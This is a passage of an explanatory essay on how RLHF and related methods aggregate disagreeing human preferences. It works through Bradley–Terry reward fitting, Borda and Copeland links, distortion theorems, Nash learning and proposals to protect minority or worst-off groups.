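The second stage uses the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic choice model. It sets the probability that a rater chooses X over Y at σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)), where *r* is the reward and σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

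Fitting one reward per answer makes sense if all raters want the same thing and sometimes slip. When they really disagree, the fit treats their disagreement as more slips. To study what happens then, researchers give each person her own utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that she chooses X over Y with probability

σ(*β* × (*u*(X) − *u*(Y))).

The number *β*, here called sharpness, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Using the same *β* for everyone implicitly compares utilities across raters, because it assumes that equal gaps in utility produce equally consistent choices in every rater.

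### A choice as a bounded score

Dividing the scores in the running example by 10 puts them on this scale. Each of the 70 majority voters has utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, while each of the 30 minority voters has 0.1, 1 and 0. B has a higher average utility (0.93) than A (0.73). Suppose A, B and C are answers to one prompt and the sharpness is 10.

A majority voter's gap between A and B is 0.1, so she chooses A with probability σ(1), or 0.731. A minority voter's gap is 0.9 the other way, so he chooses A with probability σ(−9), or about 0.0001. The share of all comparisons with B that A wins is therefore

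0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.512.

A reward fitted to these comparisons alone is higher for A, although B is better on average.

The minority loses because a choice probability works like a bounded score and can't exceed 1, however strong the preference. Suppose we measure each voter's influence as her chance of choosing the option she prefers minus her chance of choosing the other. A majority voter then adds 0.46 to A's lead, and a minority voter adds almost exactly 1 to B's. A ninefold difference in utility becomes about a twofold difference in influence. By the earlier formula, the minority must make up more than 0.46 / (0.46 + 1), or 31.6 per cent, of the population to win, compared with 10 per cent when we add utilities.

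The threshold depends on the sharpness:

| Sharpness | Chance that a majority voter chooses A over B | Chance that a minority voter chooses B over A | Share the minority must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 71.1% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.99% | 31.6% |
| 50 | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 49.7% |

Pooling comparisons comes close to adding utilities when people answer almost at random, because the answers of those who barely care mostly cancel out. If everyone reliably picks the option they prefer, pooling becomes majority rule.

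This protection for the minority depends on people with weak preferences choosing inconsistently. A rater who finds A only slightly better, but is sure about it, chooses A every time. If all 70 were like her, A would win 70 per cent of the comparisons. As with the Moral Machine, a rater who agonises over the choice can also look indifferent.

The third stage can turn a narrow lead into near certainty. A's reward exceeds B's by only 0.047 in the fit above. In Halpern and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(*t* × 0.047), where *t* is larger when the penalty for change is weaker. If the language model wrote A and B equally often before training, it writes A 51 per cent of the time afterwards when *t* is 1, 62 per cent when *t* is 10 and 99 per cent when *t* is 100.

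### What pooled choices can't reveal

Halpern and colleagues point out that different populations can produce identical pooled data. If all 100 voters preferred A to B by 0.0047, A would again win 51.2 per cent of the comparisons. A would then have the higher average utility, whereas in the running example B does. No method that uses only the pooled choices between A and B can distinguish the two populations.

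A second answer from each person would help distinguish the two populations. If people answered the same question twice and their answers were independent, 37 per cent would choose A both times in the running example, compared with 26 per cent in the population where everyone feels alike. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preferences, under certain conditions on how utilities depend on an answer's features. They also suggest recording how long people take to decide, since response times can indicate how strong their preferences are.

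### The link with the Borda count

Rewards fitted with the logistic model rank three or more answers by a version of the Borda count, provided that there are unlimited comparisons and each answer can have any reward. An answer's Borda score here is its chance of winning a comparison with an answer drawn at random from the pool that raters see.

At the best fit, the rewards correctly predict each answer's overall share of wins, since otherwise raising or lowering an answer's reward would improve the fit. An answer's predicted share of wins rises with its reward, so an answer that wins more often overall must have a higher reward than one that wins less often.

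Versions of this result go back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Anderson and colleagues stated it in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

The link changes the running example once raters also see C. Suppose all three pairs are equally common. The best-fitting rewards are then 3.12 for A, 3.22 for B and 0 for C, which lead to these predictions:

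| Comparison | Actual share won by the first option | Share the rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51.2% | 47.4% |
| A against C | 91.9% | 95.8% |
| B against C | 99.99% | 96.2% |

B now has the highest reward, even though A beats it in direct comparisons. The ordinary Borda count chose A because the minority ranked A above C, and a ranking doesn't show by how much. In the pairwise comparisons, minority voters choose C over A 27 per cent of the time, which shows how little they like A.

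How much this helps the minority depends on how often C appears. If raters see A and B equally often, B gets the higher reward only when C makes up more than about 13 per cent of the pool. If the pool has five versions each of A and B and one of C, A gets the higher reward, but adding a second version of C gives B the higher reward. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of paraphrases in the pool can determine which answer they learn to give.

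Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers closely resembling many others. This keeps near-copies from changing the rewards much, but someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

Raters can also change the result. If 11 of the 70 majority voters always choose A over B, instead of 73 per cent of the time, A overtakes B even when all three pairs are equally common. Under score voting, 23 majority voters had to exaggerate for the same result. The 11 may not be lying, since a careful rater with a mild preference for A would give the same answers.

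Two common shortcuts weaken the link with Borda. Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the rewards. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes and chooses A here. Reward models must also score answers outside their training data, usually by relying on features that many answers share. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

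### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how bad the results can be for the average user. They measure this by a method's distortion, the largest ratio, over all possible populations, of the best average utility to the average utility the method delivers. In the running example, the best average utility is 0.93 and choosing A delivers 0.73, a ratio of 1.27.

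The theorems assume logistic choices, utilities between 0 and 1 and an unlimited number of comparisons about a single prompt. Under these conditions, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2 when there are many possible answers. The proof uses a minority with strong preferences.

Suppose the sharpness is 10 and 4.8 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The special answer therefore wins half of its comparisons overall, as does every other answer, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.048, and the others have 0.0095. A method that has to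 guess among many answers will usually pick one with about a fifth of the best average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. The method looks for a policy, a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, and it does so without using a reward. When three answers beat one another in a cycle, for example, the policy gives each of them some of the time.

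1. The chosen policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. The logistic curve is steepest when two utilities are equal and flattens as they move apart. For any two answers, a person's chance of choosing X over Y is therefore at most ½ + (*β*/4) × *u*(X) − (σ(*β*) − ½) × *u*(Y).
3. Let X come from the chosen policy and Y from the best one, and average over everyone. Since the chance must be at least one-half, (*β*/4) times the chosen policy's average utility is at least (σ(*β*) − ½) times the best policy's.
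4. The best policy is therefore better by a factor of at most (*β*/4) / (σ(*β*) − ½). This is 1.08 when *β* is 1 and about 5 when *β* is 10.

Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but it doesn't always give a better result. In the running example, Nash learning always picks A, because A beats both other answers. When all three pairs are equally common, RLHF picks B, which has a higher average utility.

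For RLHF without a penalty for change, Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion is at least about *β* when *β* is large and at most about *β*²/4. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper limit to about *β*. They study voters who submit full rankings, and they use the logistic model to describe how each voter ranks any two options. In the table, *m* is the number of options.

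| Rule | Worst-case distortion in a large election |
|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning | About *β*/2 |
| Borda | About *β* |
| Copeland | About *β* |
| Plurality | At least about half of *m* or of e^*β*, whichever is smaller |
| Random dictatorship | At least about *m* |

If voters instead rank options without error, plurality has the best guarantee of any rule without a lottery, proportional to *m*² when each voter's utilities add up to 1, while Borda and Copeland have no guarantee. Errors help because they reveal how strongly people feel. Random dictatorship, which Hylland's theorem identifies as giving voters no reason to lie, does badly with or without errors because it uses only first choices.

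Distortion is a limited measure for this question. It needs a meaningful zero, since adding 1 to everyone's utilities would cut the ratio in the running example from 1.27 to 1.12. It also depends only on average utility, so choosing A looks like a modest loss even though each member of the minority gets 0.1 instead of 1.

### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian method?

The RLHF guarantees above leave out the penalty for changing the language model too much. When Gölz and colleagues include this penalty, they find that distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. Their proof uses three answers, P, Q and R. The numbers below illustrate the proof for a sharpness of 10.

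| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 9,998 people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 2 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of beating R | 0.022% | 0.025% | – |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

P is 500 times better than Q on average, but Q beats R slightly more often than P does, thanks to the two people who love Q. If R appears in the pool 30,000 times as often as P or Q, almost all the evidence about P and Q comes from comparisons with R, so Q gets the higher reward. This would do no harm if the language model could learn to write R. But if it almost never wrote R before training, and the penalty keeps it from starting, training moves it from P to Q. The bounded score made a strong minority lose in the running example, but here it lets two people defeat 9,998, because only the rarest choices affect the comparison between P and Q.

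Haghtalab returned to the problem in 2026 with Oko, Ulichney and other new co-authors. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the language model wrote before training. The paper studies a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. In a representative case, it proves that distortion is roughly proportional to *β* × *B*, where *B* limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the model's own writing. If the two frequencies match, distortion is at most proportional to *β*, which is the best possible apart from a constant.

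The two papers disagree about whether the exponential loss is a defect of RLHF itself, but their theorems are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and left open the case with no mismatch. The example above needs an enormous mismatch. With those utilities, RLHF loses a factor of 100 only if the language model's original probability of writing R was below about 10^(−180). If it was higher, training would raise it enough to recover some of the loss. By comparison, an answer that appears a thousand times as often in the comparisons as in the model's writing has a log ratio of only about 7. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* likewise describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

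The sequel's conclusion is therefore the better guide when raters compare answers written by the model that developers are about to train. It is less reassuring when the answers come from elsewhere. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even when *β* is fixed, if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena because it shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that fits the same kind of reward to users' choices between two chatbots.

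These results are all theorems about idealised raters and rewards. They show what can go wrong and under which assumptions, but not how much utility the users of any real chatbot have lost.

### Remedies in the running example

Several proposals change the goal of training to protect minorities. If only A and B are available, they would ideally give these results:

| Goal | Chance of A | Utility for each of the 70 | Utility for each of the 30 | Average |
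|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow pooled comparisons of A and B | 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Answers in proportion to first choices | 70% | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| A different answer for each group | 100% for the 70, 0% for the 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that developers know everyone's utilities and groups, which pooled comparisons don't reveal.

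### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends Nash learning to take advantage of this. Developers list the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. The method learns one policy that depends on a user's groups. Within each group, no fixed policy beats it by much on average.

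With enough comparisons, the distortion within each group is at most about *β*/2, measured against the best single policy for that group. Nash learning gives the same guarantee for the whole population. The guarantee within groups improves when the groups reflect what people want. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer and the penalty for change permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership carries no information about preferences, the general guarantee can't be improved.

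Small groups need a lot of data to get a strong guarantee. For a prompt with four answers, ten groups and no penalty for change, the paper's formula gives only a loose guarantee to a group with 5 per cent of the users, even after a million comparisons. With 95 per cent confidence, no alternative policy's share of wins against the policy the group gets exceeds its share of losses by more than about 22 percentage points. The formula describes the worst case, and the method may do much better in practice.

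Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used separate ratings to measure the results. The method's average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A second, exploratory test used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question. In both tests the method chose from a short fixed list, so the results don't show how well it would work when a language model has to write its own answers.

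Coffee is also the easiest kind of case, because nobody minds what other people drink. Moral preferences often concern what happens to others. If the 30 rate A at 0.1 because they think it helps people do something wrong, giving them B while the other 70 still get A does not address their objection. Separate answers resolve the conflict only if nobody cares which answers other people get.

### Answers in proportion to support

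In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a model's answers to reflect how many people support each one. In their example, two answers have almost equal support. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the slightly more popular answer, and a tiny shift in opinion would make them always give the other.

They propose two conditions. Under population-proportional alignment, an answer's probability must be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best. Under population-bounded manipulability, if a share *w* of people like an answer best, they can't raise its probability above *γ*₁ × *w* + *γ*₂ by misreporting their preferences, where *γ*₁ is positive and *γ*₁ + *γ*₂ = 1. In the strictest case, *γ*₁ is 1, and a group of 30 per cent can't raise its favourite's probability above 30 per cent.

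RLHF and Nash learning fail both conditions. Random dictatorship satisfies both, but developers can't calculate it from pooled comparisons. Suppose half the raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Raters then split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly on every pair if half rank the answers Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Under random dictatorship, X should get half the probability in the first population and none in the second, yet the pooled comparisons are the same.

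Kim and colleagues therefore work out every set of group sizes that could have produced the data and choose a policy close to all of them. They prove that this method satisfies weaker versions of both conditions. Developers can also adjust it to favour an answer that beats all the others in majority votes.

The method assumes that each rater has a fixed ranking. If that holds in the running example, the method would find that 70 per cent of people like A best and 30 per cent like B best. But if people choose logistically with a sharpness of 10, A wins only 51.2 per cent of its comparisons with B, and the method would estimate the groups at about 51 and 49 per cent. The minority would gain, but only because the method overestimates its size.

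Like random dictatorship, proportionality ignores strength of preference and can't favour a compromise that everyone likes second best. Kim and colleagues tested their method on recommendation tasks and on a language model, so it has gone further towards practical use than the coffee experiment. Researchers can use those tests to check whether a model's answers follow the shares of opinion among its raters, but not whether they should, which is especially open to question if a chatbot would give one person contradictory moral advice on different days.

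### Protecting whoever is worst off

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training a model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the running example, the model would write B 90 per cent of the time, which gives everyone a utility of 0.91. The sizes of the groups don't affect this result. If only one voter in 100 belonged to the minority, the model would still write B 90 per cent of the time, even though the average utility would be 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B.

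This strongly protects the five patients whom score voting failed, but it requires comparing levels of utility, not just gaps. One comparison per person doesn't even reveal the gaps. An even split in the answers may mean that nobody cares or that half the population feels strongly each way. Developers also need to know who belongs to which group, and a group can gain by exaggerating how badly off it is.

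In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat this goal as one of a family of related goals. They assume that developers have already learned each person's preferences, and that a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. They measure how much each person gains from a model compared with tossing a coin between the two options in each decision. This gain depends linearly on a single list of numbers that summarises the model's choices. Finding the model with the highest total gain is then a standard optimisation problem, and developers can add limits on how much any person or group may lose.

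A limit on each person's loss protects people however few they are. Suppose only five of the 100 voters have the minority's utilities, so that A has the higher total. If the model always chooses A, each of the five loses 0.45 compared with a coin toss. With a limit of 0.2, the model could choose A at most 72 per cent of the time. Unlike maximising the utility of the worst-off group, this lets the majority's preference prevail as long as nobody's loss exceeds the limit, so the result depends on where developers set it.

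Using a coin toss as the starting point affects the result. When the only decision is between A and B, any departure from a coin toss leaves one group worse off, so maximising the smallest gain over that starting point leads to a coin toss. Maximising the smallest utility instead led to B 90 per cent of the time.

Deciding several questions together leaves more room for agreement. In the earlier pair of questions, the 70 prefer A to B by 0.1 and G to H by 0.9, while the 30 prefer B to A by 0.9 and H to G by 0.1. If the model chooses B and G, everyone gains 0.4 over the two questions.

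### Removing the reason to exaggerate

Wojtowicz and colleagues also look for methods that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. One is to hold a separate vote on each decision and count only which option each person prefers. Nobody can then gain by exaggerating, but strong preferences count no more than weak ones. With majority votes on the two questions above, A and G win, so each of the 70 gains 0.5 and each of the 30 loses 0.5.

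The other is random dictatorship, in which one person drawn at random decides. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected gains by varying its choices from case to case, so no one person has to decide every case.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate these methods with people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The guarantee against lying is a theorem about the reports that go into the calculation, so it doesn't cover the earlier step of estimating each person's preferences from noisy choices. For that step, they point to separate work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose method fits a reward for each rater and takes a median, but is only approximately proof against lying.
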